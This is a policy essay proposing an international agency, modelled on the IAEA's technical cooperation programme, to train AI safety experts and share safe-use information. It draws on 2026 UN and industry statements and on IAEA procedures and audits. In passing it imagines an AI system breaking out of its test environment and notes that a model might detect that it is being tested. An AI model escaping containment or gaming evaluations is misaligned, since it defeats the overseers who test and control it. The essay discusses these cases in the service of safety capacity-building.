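# An International Agency to Train AI Safety Experts and Share Safe-Use Information

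## The proposal and its nuclear model

One proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI) is to create a treaty body that would train AI safety experts and share technical information about safe use among its member states. Both functions are modelled on the founding treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civil nuclear technology and inspects their nuclear sites. Inspecting AI companies, limiting how powerful AI may become and punishing those who break the limits are separate ideas. A treaty could include them as well, or it could cover only training and information sharing.

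The agency might place an engineer from Ghana's communications ministry in a British government laboratory for three months, where she would learn to test whether a chatbot gives usable help to someone trying to make a poison. If a country's tax office wanted to hand casework to an AI system, the agency might send two specialists to help the office decide which checks the system must pass first. When an AI system breaks out of its test environment, the agency could send every member a technical account of how that happened and what would have stopped it. The IAEA calls a funded placement like the engineer's a "fellowship", and it calls the combination of training, expert visits, equipment and advice "technical cooperation".

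### From "peaceful" to "safe"

Article III of the IAEA Statute lists what the organisation may do. Paragraph A.3 lets it help countries share scientific and technical knowledge about "peaceful uses of atomic energy", and paragraph A.4 lets it "encourage the exchange and training of scientists and experts" in the same field. Both paragraphs follow the words "The Agency is authorized", which grant a power but impose no duty, so neither requires a state to send or host a trainee or hand over a document. An AI treaty that copied only these two clauses would create an office that was allowed to help but had no claim on anyone's experts, files or money. Members would owe it something only if the treaty added duties, perhaps just a duty of conduct, which requires effort but not a stated result.

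The Statute's clauses still read smoothly if "safe uses of AI" replaces "peaceful uses of atomic energy", but "safe" sets a different kind of limit than "peaceful" does. "Peaceful" excludes one purpose, the military one. The word can be hard to apply because much nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning useful for both harmless and harmful ends. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Still, the question is whether the purpose is military, and in principle that has a yes-or-no answer.

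Safety is a matter of degree. A medical chatbot may be safe enough for a nurse who checks its answers but unsafe for a patient alone at home, and it may do well in English but badly in Twi. Before members can say what belongs in a course on safe use, they need at least a rough standard for how many wrong answers are too many, for which users, and how to count them.

Paragraph A.6 of the IAEA Statute gives the agency a separate power to "establish or adopt" safety standards and to apply them to its own operations and to those that use its help. The standards apply to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state asks. An AI agency that had the training and information clauses but no counterpart to A.6 would have to rely on a safety standard from outside its own treaty. It could borrow one, or it could teach several competing test methods and let members choose. It would probably have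 to start with the second approach, since specialists do not yet agree on how to show that an advanced AI system is safe.

Replacing "peaceful" with "safe" also lets military uses back in. A targeting system that hits only what its operators aim at might pass an engineer's test of safety, but it would not be peaceful. A treaty meant to keep armies out of the agency's training would have to exclude them explicitly. The organisers of a UN summit on AI safety in November 2026 avoided the problem by leaving military uses off the agenda, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

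In another respect, the AI version is narrower than the original. The IAEA spreads nuclear technology itself, from radiotherapy to power reactors. The AI agency would spread safe-use information, meaning technical knowledge that helps a state use AI without serious harm, such as test methods, protective measures and incident reports. Most of the people it would teach can already buy AI, and they would learn how to judge and contain it.

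### The Atoms for Peace bargain

The nuclear clauses grew out of a bargain. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity supply.

More ambitious schemes had already failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the attempts from 1944 to 1951 to bring atomic energy under international control. The United States presented the best known, the Baruch Plan, in June 1946. The Soviet Union proposed its own plan within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Atoms for Peace instead left the arsenals in place and offered other countries help with civil uses, on the condition that they did not use that help to make weapons.

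The Statute, in force since 1957, has a half for each side of that trade. Article II sets the IAEA the aim of enlarging "the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The same article then requires it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Training, information and supplies carry out the first aim. Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts material to weapons, carry out the second. (AI companies use the same word for the filters and other protective measures in their products, which are a different thing.)

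The Statute ties inspection mainly to assistance. Under paragraph A.5, the IAEA applies safeguards to what it supplies or arranges, and to anything else only when a state or the parties to an arrangement request it. Safeguards can also cover "information", so the drafters did not assume that knowledge was harmless. Inspection expanded far beyond this after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Most people now associate the IAEA with inspection rather than assistance.

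It is unclear how much of the bargain carries over to AI. In 1957 few governments could get a reactor or the people to run one, so they had reason to accept some intrusive inspections in return for the IAEA's help. Training in how to test chatbots gives governments less reason to open their data centres to inspectors. But an agency that only trains experts and shares information would ask for so little in return that it may not need to offer much.

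Zaidi and Dafoe list reasons why nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI, some of which matter more to an inspectorate than to a training body. For instance, they judge nuclear developments easier to verify from outside, which is a serious obstacle to AI inspections but hardly affects a fellowship programme. They also note that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI. This difference is at least as much of a problem for a training body as for an inspectorate. A government that wanted to lend out reactor physicists in the 1950s often already employed them, but many of the people who best understand a leading AI model work for the company that made it, which a treaty between states would not directly bind. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect accidents with AI to be harder to manage than accidents with nuclear weapons or power plants,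 which are not complex adaptive systems. If they are right, a course in safe use would go out of date quickly and would never be as settled as a course in radiation protection.

### Why a country that only uses AI would want the help

For the agency's purposes, an AI safety expert is someone who can test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, judge protective measures or respond to incidents. Such people are scarce partly because the field is young and its subject changes with each new model. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Anyone can download a set of test questions, but it is harder to tell whether a model failed because it can't do the task or because the tester asked badly. People mostly learn to tell the difference by working beside someone experienced. Know-how that nobody can fully write down is usually called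 tacit knowledge. Practice also requires access to the leading models and enough computing power to run them at length. Few places have both, and those that do compete to hire the people who have learned.

Several richer governments have responded by founding AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. The institutes' names vary, and the American one has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) calls for making CAISI the main federal institution for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. An institute typically gets a model from its developer, sometimes before release, and has specialists test it. Some measure whether the model could help a novice develop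 a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others try to get it to answer requests it would normally refuse. The developer learns the results and can fix the problems, and ministers get an assessment that does not come from the company selling the model.

Most countries have nothing comparable. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that many lack the computing power and talent to develop AI, and also the capacity to test models from elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. He cited a World Bank count, reported by Global Issues, of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. These teams are only a rough proxy for AI safety expertise, and the World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, compared with more than 80 as high-income. The gap is still large after adjusting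 for the number of countries, at about six teams per high-income country and one for every four low-income countries. Countries also differ in diplomatic experience. Of those present at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in remarks carried by allAfrica (2026).

A country with no AI industry still has reason to work on AI safety itself, because developers test mostly for their own markets, while harm occurs wherever people use the product. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in November 2026 that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A company in California has little commercial reason to look for these faults in a language with 300,000 speakers. The panel sees value in countries running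 tests in their own languages to find them.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a state that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people, Tan Huiting (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. According to allAfrica, she also wants a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. The switch would be useful only if the government had someone who could tell when to use it.

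### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

The political calls began in 2023 with a proposal for inspection. In May of that year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. PulseAugur's *OpenAI proposes superintelligence governance, international oversight* summarises that body's tasks as inspecting, auditing and regulating systems above a capability threshold. A month later, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

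OpenAI returned to the idea three times in the early summer of 2026, each time describing a somewhat different body. On 13 May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared the proposed body to the IAEA in its role of setting safety standards.

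The June version came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organisation that "helps coordinate leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk". One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They mention shared safety standards, but not the IAEA or training experts. The organisation would deal with the few leading AI companies, and a country like Barbados would benefit only indirectly.

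In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, Altman came nearest to Eisenhower's 1953 bargain, which offered access in exchange for good conduct. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a forum that sets standards, supplies impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and dangers, and "makes the technology available" to the countries and firms that join and follow its rules. He named the IAEA as one of his models, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The impartial analysis would count as safe-use information if members received it, but the forum would mainly offer AI itself rather than the skill to judge it.

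By September the subject had reached the top of the UN's agenda, and speakers were mostly asking for control. Guterres warned on 16 September that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed him, told AFP the same day that states should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) was written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that itself wants licensing and a halt to the most dangerous work. It reports that in the following week Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international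 scheme to govern AI. That rejection has no obvious exception for a training body, even though one would demand less of Washington than an inspectorate would.

The clearest requests for sharing came from two company heads who addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces parts of both speeches. Altman asked for "accurate and speedy incident reporting" and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. His request closely matches paragraph A.3 of the Statute, applied to AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a rival developer, asked for a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. He also asked for verification systems so that states "can verify each other's commitments", which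 belongs to the inspecting half. Verification is needed when a state is unwilling to report bad news through the notification system.

Help for countries without expertise became a central concern at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Mottley's government hosted together in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Guterres called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). According to allAfrica, its elements include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country implement the measures. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building. At the summit he argued that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would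 let countries learn from one another. Participants proposed regional pools of AI processors and, in their closing call to action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South.

The Bridgetown appeal is the closest of these to paragraphs A.3 and A.4, but it does not ask for an agency. Gill had said three days earlier, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation, but it is a framework", one that countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. Guterres next made the nuclear comparison on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". He did not cite the IAEA's training work. He leaves office at the end of December, so most of the year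 he gave the member states will fall under his successor.

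## How the IAEA's technical cooperation programme works

The IAEA does most of its training through its technical cooperation programme. The IAEA reported that in 2024 the programme had 810 active projects and helped 151 countries and territories, including 36 of the least developed countries. A national project serves one country, and a regional project serves several neighbours. Interregional projects bring together countries from different parts of the world, often for courses.

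### From a national wish list to a vote in Vienna

If a country has one radiotherapy machine and wants a second, along with the physicists and nurses to run it, the hospital's request normally goes to the IAEA through the national liaison officer, who coordinates the country's part in the programme. More than 160 of these officers, from 122 countries, met in Vienna in November 2024 to review current projects and plan the next round, according to the IAEA's *Director General Opens National Liaison Office Meeting* (2024).

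The officer usually starts from a country programme framework, a document in which the government and IAEA staff agree on which national needs nuclear techniques could help meet. If the framework doesn't mention cancer care, the hospital will struggle to get its machine onto the national list. The government decides which projects go on that list, though IAEA staff may propose regional and interregional projects after consulting the countries concerned.

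The programme runs in two-year cycles. For the 2026–2027 cycle, the IAEA's guidelines set this timetable:

| Date | Who acts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | IAEA staff | Send the guidelines to governments |
| 31 May 2024 | Governments | Submit a list of proposed projects |
| 30 June 2024 | IAEA staff | Comment on the list |
| 31 August 2024 | Governments | Submit full draft designs |
| January to April 2025 | IAEA staff | Review the drafts, once for technical content and twice for quality |
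| 17 May 2025 | Governments | Submit final designs |
| 30 July 2025 | IAEA staff | Clear the proposed programme |
| November 2025 | Committee, then Board of Governors | Review and approve the programme |

The government's side also does much of the design work. A project leader at the hospital, whom the IAEA calls the counterpart, drafts the design with the liaison officer. They work with two IAEA officials, a programme management officer who looks after that country's projects and a technical officer who knows the field. The draft must describe the starting situation, the intended results and the indicators that would show whether the project had achieved them. For the radiotherapy project, one indicator might be the number of patients treated each year.

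IAEA staff then check whether the plan is technically feasible and whether it raises any safety, security or safeguards issues, according to the IAEA's *TC Programme Reference Desk*. They also apply a 2002 test called the central criterion, which requires a project to address "an area of real need" in which a national programme already has "strong government commitment and support" (IAEA, *TC Programme Quality Criteria*, 2020). A project for a cancer hospital that the health ministry has neglected for years would probably fail, however badly patients needed the machine. The test is harsh, but equipment tends to go unused when nobody has budgeted for staff or repairs.

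The IAEA considers only projects that use "well-developed, mature" nuclear techniques, such as radiotherapy. The same rule would cause trouble in an AI treaty, because much of what AI safety experts do relies on methods that are still unsettled. An AI agency would have to drop the rule or interpret it loosely.

Governments also take the last step. The 35-country Board of Governors approves the programme after its Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee has reviewed it. The 2026–2027 programme contained 452 proposed projects, according to a summary by the news site AllMind of the Director General's statement to the Board. The committee met for two days that November. Delegations receive the documents in October, but a two-day meeting leaves little time to debate each project, so the secretariat (the IAEA's staff) does most of the screening.

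Work starts on the 1 January after the Board's vote, almost two years after the first letter to governments. On 16 February 2026, less than seven weeks into the new cycle, the IAEA invited proposals for 2028–2029, with a deadline of 31 May. If the next round follows the same calendar, a government that discovered a need in June 2026 would wait until January 2030 for a new project, unless it could fit the need into an existing one or obtain an exception. Exceptions are possible, and in June 2026 the G-77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries, backed talks on an "off cycle" project to help the Palestinians with health, farming, water and food safety (G-77 and China, 2026).

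Two years' notice is tolerable for radiotherapy, where a machine may stay in service for a decade or more, but a course on testing AI models would be out of date before it began. The first students on a course designed in August 2024 would have arrived in 2026 to practise on examples from models that most users had already abandoned. The agency could keep the IAEA's cycle for slow work, such as helping a government set up a testing office, but it would need a much faster route for course content and urgent expert visits.

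### What can stop a project

Some of the obstacles are administrative. A country that wants help must first have signed a supplementary agreement with the IAEA, which sets the legal terms. Under that agreement the country also has to get equipment through customs, move it from the port, insure it and maintain it. Recipients of national projects, except the least developed countries, pay 5 per cent of the core funding, and at least half of that must arrive before work begins. A project with €400,000 of core funding therefore cannot start until the country has paid at least €10,000.

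Safety requirements can also delay a project. If a project delivers a radiation source or related equipment, the IAEA's Department of Nuclear Safety and Security reviews it, and the country must first meet the main requirements of the international radiation safety standards. The country needs a working national system for controlling radiation, which the reviewers judge largely from a database to which both the government and the IAEA contribute. Each government can see only its own entry, which probably makes candid entries more likely, because a country with a weak regulator does not have to reveal this to other countries.

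This review is the programme's closest equivalent to a test of whether a country is ready for what it has requested. It applies to sources and equipment, so a project that only trains people goes through the secretariat's general screening but not this review. The AI agency would provide almost entirely training and information, so if it copied the nuclear rules unchanged, most of its work would not face their strictest check.

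Political objections are rarer and harder to settle. Most of the record of them comes from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending for Congress. In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with a heavy water reactor near Arak, saying it would make medical isotopes. The United States and other members objected that the reactor could also produce plutonium for weapons, and the IAEA refused the request.

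The IAEA can refuse a single dangerous project more easily than it can cut off all help to a country. IAEA officials told GAO that the Statute gave the secretariat no power to limit help to a country, even when the Board had found that country in breach of its obligations. The Board made such a finding against Iran in September 2005, but Iran's projects were not restricted until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had passed a resolution on its nuclear activities.

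The IAEA can approve a project in a country it is investigating. In 2008, Syria wanted a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the IAEA was looking into claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor. Several countries, including the United States, called approval "wholly inappropriate". The Director General replied that blocking the project before anyone had verified the claims would be inappropriate. The Board approved it that November, and the United States didn't try to stop it after receiving assurances that the IAEA would monitor the work closely and make sure any equipment was used only for its stated purpose.

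A project that gets through all of this can still stall. In June 2026 the G-77 and China complained of visa restrictions on trainees and experts from developing countries, and of delays and denials of equipment, which they called long-standing and arbitrary. The programme as a whole spent or committed 86 per cent of its 2024 budget by the end of the year, but the rate varied widely between countries. It was 97 per cent in Honduras and 15 per cent in Bolivia, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). The figures don't show whether visas, customs, staff turnover or something else caused the differences. Visas are a concern for an AI agency because most of the leading laboratories are in the United States and China, and fellows would have to enter those countries to train at them.

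The team must report on its project every year while it is running. For 2025, counterparts had until the end of January 2026 to submit their progress reports, and liaison officers had until 27 February to approve them, according to the IAEA's *Welcome to the Preparation of the 2026-2027 TC Programme*. When the project ends, the team writes a final report evaluating its own work, so a hospital that hopes for another project is also the main source of information on how well its last one went.

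### The forms of help

Fellowships placed 1,098 people in foreign laboratories, hospitals and regulators' offices in 2024. Another 685 people made scientific visits, which are shorter and mostly suit senior staff who want to see how an institution is run. For the radiotherapy project, a young physicist might spend several months in a teaching hospital abroad, while the physicist's head of department might visit the same hospital for a week.

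Training courses reach more people for less time. The programme ran 180 of them in 2024 for 3,710 participants, or about 20 per course. Some include a lot of practical work. *Agenda item 3* (2026), by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, describes a workshop that Australia hosted near Sydney in March 2026 for water specialists from the Pacific islands. They learned to trace groundwater by its isotopes through lectures, laboratory demonstrations and field sampling.

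The programme also sends experts to train staff on the job, help with technical analyses and recommend changes, according to the IAEA's *Expert/Lecturer Technical Cooperation Programme*. An expert might spend a week at the hospital checking that the new machine delivers the dose it is set to. In 2024, 1,864 people carried out 2,537 expert assignments and 526 lecturing assignments. IAEA employees took on more than a quarter of these. People with jobs elsewhere did most of the rest, so the programme depends on hospitals, universities and regulators being willing to lend their staff. An AI agency would also need employers to lend staff, but those employers are much more anxious about losing people.

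Projects often include equipment as well as training. In the radiotherapy project, the machine is the expensive part, and the IAEA expects the government or an outside donor to help pay for such large purchases.

Networks are meant to continue the help after a project ends. The IAEA supports regional networks for nuclear education in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its cancer initiative, Rays of Hope, has 18 "anchor centres", which are established institutions that act as regional hubs. Eleven of them are in developing countries that belong to the G-77 and China.

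Nuclear security, which means protecting material and facilities from theft and sabotage, has its own training institutions. Many countries have a Nuclear Security Support Centre, which trains guards, customs officers and regulators and helps keep detection equipment working. The IAEA encourages these centres and links them in a network. It also runs its own training and demonstration centre at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, for skills that national institutions do not commonly teach. This arrangement would suit AI safety fairly well. Countries could run routine training themselves, and the AI agency would need to build only what its members could not reasonably provide, such as a secure laboratory for practising dangerous-capability tests.

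The interregional project INT2024, for example, helps countries that are starting or expanding nuclear power to build the necessary institutions. It draws on three earlier four-year projects in the same field. In late May 2026 the IAEA wrote to liaison officers about a five-day course in Beijing that September on the systems a country needs for safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Interregional Training Course on Enhancing National Safeguards Infrastructure* (2026). Another course, on writing safety regulations for nuclear power plants, was scheduled for two working weeks in Addis Ababa from 23 November, and governments had to nominate candidates by 21 August, according to the IAEA's *Interregional Training Course on Drafting Regulations*. For a one-week course of this type, the IAEA planned lectures, case studies, interactive exercises and a site visit, taught by its own staff and outside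 experts.

The Addis Ababa course is closer than the radiotherapy project to what the AI agency would do. It was meant for officials from countries new to nuclear power, who would learn to regulate a technology built mostly by foreign companies. Two weeks is long enough to show these officials what good regulations contain but much too short to train a reactor inspector. The IAEA relies on fellowships and repeated expert visits to teach skills that deep.

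### Who gets trained, and where

The number of people the programme reaches has recovered strongly since the COVID-19 pandemic, as the IAEA's figures show:

| Year | Fellows and scientific visitors | Training courses | Course participants | Expert and lecturer assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 517 | 32 | 691 | 979 |
| 2021 | 743 | 119 | 2,817 | 1,686 |
| 2022 | 1,436 | 161 | 3,072 | 2,057 |
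| 2023 | 1,873 | 198 | 3,944 | 2,699 |
| 2024 | 1,783 | 180 | 3,710 | 3,063 |

Training dipped slightly in 2024, while expert visits continued to grow. The totals average only about 12 fellows and visitors and 25 course participants for each of the 151 countries and territories.

I would have expected most trainees to go to rich countries.

About 59 per cent of placements in 2024 were in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean. Morocco hosted 112 fellows and scientific visitors, compared with 51 in the United States. Ghana sent 23 people abroad on fellowships and visits and received 62. It also supplied 21 experts and lecturers to other countries' projects and received 14 expert visits.

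Countries like Ghana and Morocco can teach because they have had decades to build up their own hospitals, laboratories and regulators. Trainees also benefit, since working conditions at a hospital in Accra may be closer to their own than those at one in Boston. The AI agency would start with a handful of possible hosts, nearly all of them in rich countries or China. If it wanted hosts as widely spread as the IAEA's, it would have to train future teachers from the beginning and accept that this would take years.

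Taking part also creates work for the recipient country. Latvia's radiation safety centre handled 255 event notices from the IAEA and other organisations in 2025 and nominated 114 people for 76 of the events, according to VVD (2026), the state environmental service to which the centre belongs. In the same year, 20 Latvians went on fellowships, scientific visits or training courses through the programme. Somebody has to read the notices, find candidates who can be spared and fill in the forms. In a small ministry with one official responsible for AI, this could take up much of that official's week.

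### What the auditors found

All these figures show how many people attended a course, but not whether they learned anything or still use it. In 1997, GAO found that most of the evaluations it examined did not measure the impact of the help. It also found that the vast majority of projects involved no sensitive nuclear material or technology, though some help had gone to countries that posed a proliferation risk. On its recommendation, the US government began to review project proposals for that risk.

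The second audit ran from December 2007 to March 2009 and covered the years 1997 to 2007. The auditors interviewed officials at the State Department, the Department of Energy, the US national laboratories and the IAEA, and they analysed the IAEA's financial and project records. The IAEA did not let them interview the officials who oversaw a sample of projects, and it restricted information about its internal safeguards reviews. GAO therefore dropped its plan to assess how much the projects had improved nuclear safety, and it drew no conclusion on whether the internal reviews worked.

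Its best-known finding is that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as state sponsors of terrorism, received $55.7 million over the 11 years through 111 projects. Neither the United States nor the IAEA systematically tried to limit this. The total is less than $1.3 million per country per year, and the projects included disease treatment and crop improvement as well as nuclear power. However, three Iranian projects directly concerned the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and the State Department had concluded that the United States and other responsible suppliers would refuse to transfer such technology directly to Iran.

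The findings on screening are more troubling because they apply to every recipient. American experts reviewed 1,565 proposals from 1998 to 2006, but had only the title for 97 per cent of them. A title such as "strengthening laboratory capacity" (an invented example) could describe many kinds of project. The reviewers still flagged 43 proposals as carrying some risk, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. The State Department could document its response to the reviewers' concerns in only one case.

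GAO also found that the IAEA did not systematically track whether former fellows were still working on peaceful programmes. Tracking would be harder in AI, where people change employers often and the same skills are useful to a regulator, a company and an army. But a short survey of former fellows every year or two would cost little and would also show how many had left public service for better-paid jobs.

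The IAEA's measurement of results had improved little since 1997. Its performance measures dated from 2002 and did not capture outcomes such as how many more cancer patients a project had helped to treat. The agency's internal auditor had also criticised these measures. The IAEA did not systematically check whether countries had continued the work after projects ended.

The IAEA's head of technical cooperation defended the programme's openness to all members. She told GAO that staff judged requests on technical merit and development priorities, and that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. In her view, only the Board could decide to exclude a member. One practical argument for this position is that a secretariat that ranked its members politically would soon lose the cooperation of those it ranked low.

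The State Department agreed with seven of GAO's ten recommendations and took no position on the other three. It strongly opposed a separate suggestion that Congress consider withholding the American share of the money spent on the listed countries. The fund pools its contributions, so withholding would not stop any particular project, and the department feared that it would weaken American influence in the IAEA. The department also said that nobody had shown that a project in any of these countries had contributed to a weapons programme, and that the IAEA's internal checks were adequate. GAO replied that the department had too little information to be fully confident of either point. The evidence in the audit supports GAO's reply, though the audit did not find a case of misuse.

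In March 2011 GAO told Congress that more progress was still needed on its recommendations. Governments were still discussing how to measure results in June 2026, when the EU noted the IAEA's efforts to improve evaluation with "verifiable and transparent indicators" (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Ageny (IAEA)*, 2026). At the same meeting the G-77 and China called the existing criteria for screening and evaluating projects "sufficient and effective", rejected any conditions on help, and insisted that nuclear security should not be a prerequisite for a project. These countries receive much of the help, and they have seats on the Board that would have to approve stricter rules. An AI agency that wanted tighter screening or independent evaluation would find it easier to write them into its founding treaty than to add them after its members had grown used to working without them.

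## How the agency would train and exchange AI safety experts

The agency would have to decide what its trainees should be able to do before it could tell whether its training worked. Most governments would hire an AI safety expert to run evaluations, judge developers' claims about the safety of their products, buy AI systems for public bodies, or handle incidents, and only the first of these jobs requires much programming.

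### What each job requires

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about doses of medicine. The evaluator has to decide what counts as dangerous, write questions the way patients would ask them, ask each one many times in several forms, and get a pharmacist to grade the answers. She also needs to know enough statistics to see how little a small test proves. If the chatbot gives 20 safe answers out of 20, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

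Judging a developer's claims mostly means reading its safety reports and knowing what they can leave out, such as which version of the model the company tested, whether its filters were on, who graded the results, and whether the model could detect that it was being tested. An auditor or a drug regulator already has much of this skill. A procurement officer needs less technical knowledge and more legal knowledge. A good contract lets the government test a system before paying for it, requires the supplier to announce any change of model, and gives the government the logs after a failure.

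Incident handlers learn mainly from exercises in which they must decide, with poor information, whether to switch a system off, which records to save and whom to warn. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, reserves its top tier for emergency cooperation that includes practical exercises. Countries that merely belong to an emergency cooperation organisation get Tier C.

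Current programmes give some idea of how long training takes. Opportunities for Youth (2026) advertised a programme running from 8 September to 18 December 2026, with five weeks of seminars and expert-led training followed by research. Participants can specialise in governance, security or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend). A fellowship in Cambridge lasts ten weeks, according to C2D3's *ERA*, and HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* describes an in-person programme of about eleven weeks. Programmes therefore seem to allow ten to fifteen weeks for a capable beginner to finish one supervised project, which is much less time than it takes to become an independent tester.

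The content of the training matters as much as its length. Fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, spend ten weeks working with a mentor. Opportunities for Africans lists possible subjects, including evaluations, government purchasing of AI, and the ability of models to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Past fellows have written policy memos, briefed officials, published an op-ed and organised a conference for 200 people. This is good preparation for reviewing a company's claims or advising a minister, but it would not by itself train someone to be an evaluator. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* also presents the fellowship as a step towards a career at leading organisations, whereas the agency would want its fellows to return home.

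### Choosing people and finding them a place

Willing applicants are easy to find. The first Cooperative AI Fellowship in Africa accepted about one applicant in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, and its fellows came from countries as far apart as Sudan, Brazil and Singapore. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, since applying takes little effort, but such a low acceptance rate still suggests a shortage of supervised places.

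An open competition of this kind tends to find the best young researchers, but they may have no government job waiting for them. The IAEA asks governments to nominate people, and a ministry may send whoever is senior or well connected rather than the most able candidate. The agency could combine the two methods by asking a government to nominate several candidates for a post it had already created, then choosing among them with a practical test. For example, it could give each candidate 50 chatbot answers and ask what can and cannot be concluded from them.

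Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants applicants to its Model Transparency team to have a strong record of research in technical AI safety or a neighbouring field. Few small states could find five such people, and other employers would soon try to hire them away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends looking for experts in adjacent fields, which seems more realistic. A hospital statistician or a bank's fraud analyst could learn to run evaluations, and a security engineer to handle AI incidents. Serving officials are also willing to study. CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026) reports that an East African fellowship for policymakers and regulators had completed two cohorts by January 2026.

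The best placements would be in AI safety institutes, if these had room. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, drawn from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories, and is one of the few places where a fellow could watch specialists test an advanced model from beginning to end. But every fellow takes up a specialist's time. GovAI, a research organisation, already has an arrangement that requires less of it. Its fellows worked in summer 2026 on projects that AISI and others had proposed, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Fellows can do useful work for an institute this way without being based there, but they see less of how its staff think.

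She also needs models to practise on. An ordinary paid account is enough to test how a chatbot performs in Twi. For more intrusive tests, she can practise on a rented server with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. To find out what a leading model could do for someone who got past its filters, she needs a version without them, which developers give to very few people. She would probably use it only in the host's building, under the host's agreement with the developer. After the fellowship, she would know how to test such a model but no longer have access to it. Unless the agency also negotiated access for national teams, she would gradually lose that skill.

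### Five forms of training

The agency could use short courses, fellowships, secondments (loans of staff from one employer to another), visiting teams and regional centres. The costs below are rough planning assumptions that include travel but not the trainee's salary at home.

| Form | Cost | What people learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short course, one or two weeks | $5,000 per person | Basic terms, common faults, what to ask a supplier | They never use it |
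| Fellowship in an AI safety institute, three months | $45,000 per person | Running and interpreting tests under supervision | Leaks from the host, job offers from companies |
| Secondment to the agency, one year | $150,000 per person | How many countries deal with the same problem | The home office loses a scarce expert |
| Visiting team of three, two weeks | $50,000 per visit | A whole office learns on its own systems | The visitors do the work themselves |
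| Regional centre | $2 million per year | Repeated practice, partly in local languages | It falls behind the leading institutes |

A procurement officer may need only the short course and a visit. For evaluators, the course is best used to screen candidates for the fellowship, since nine people can take it for the price of one placement. The visiting team would come after the fellow returns, when her colleagues have a real system to test and she can explain how the ministry works. Secondments suit people who already have some experience, and a team of five can hardly spare more than one person.

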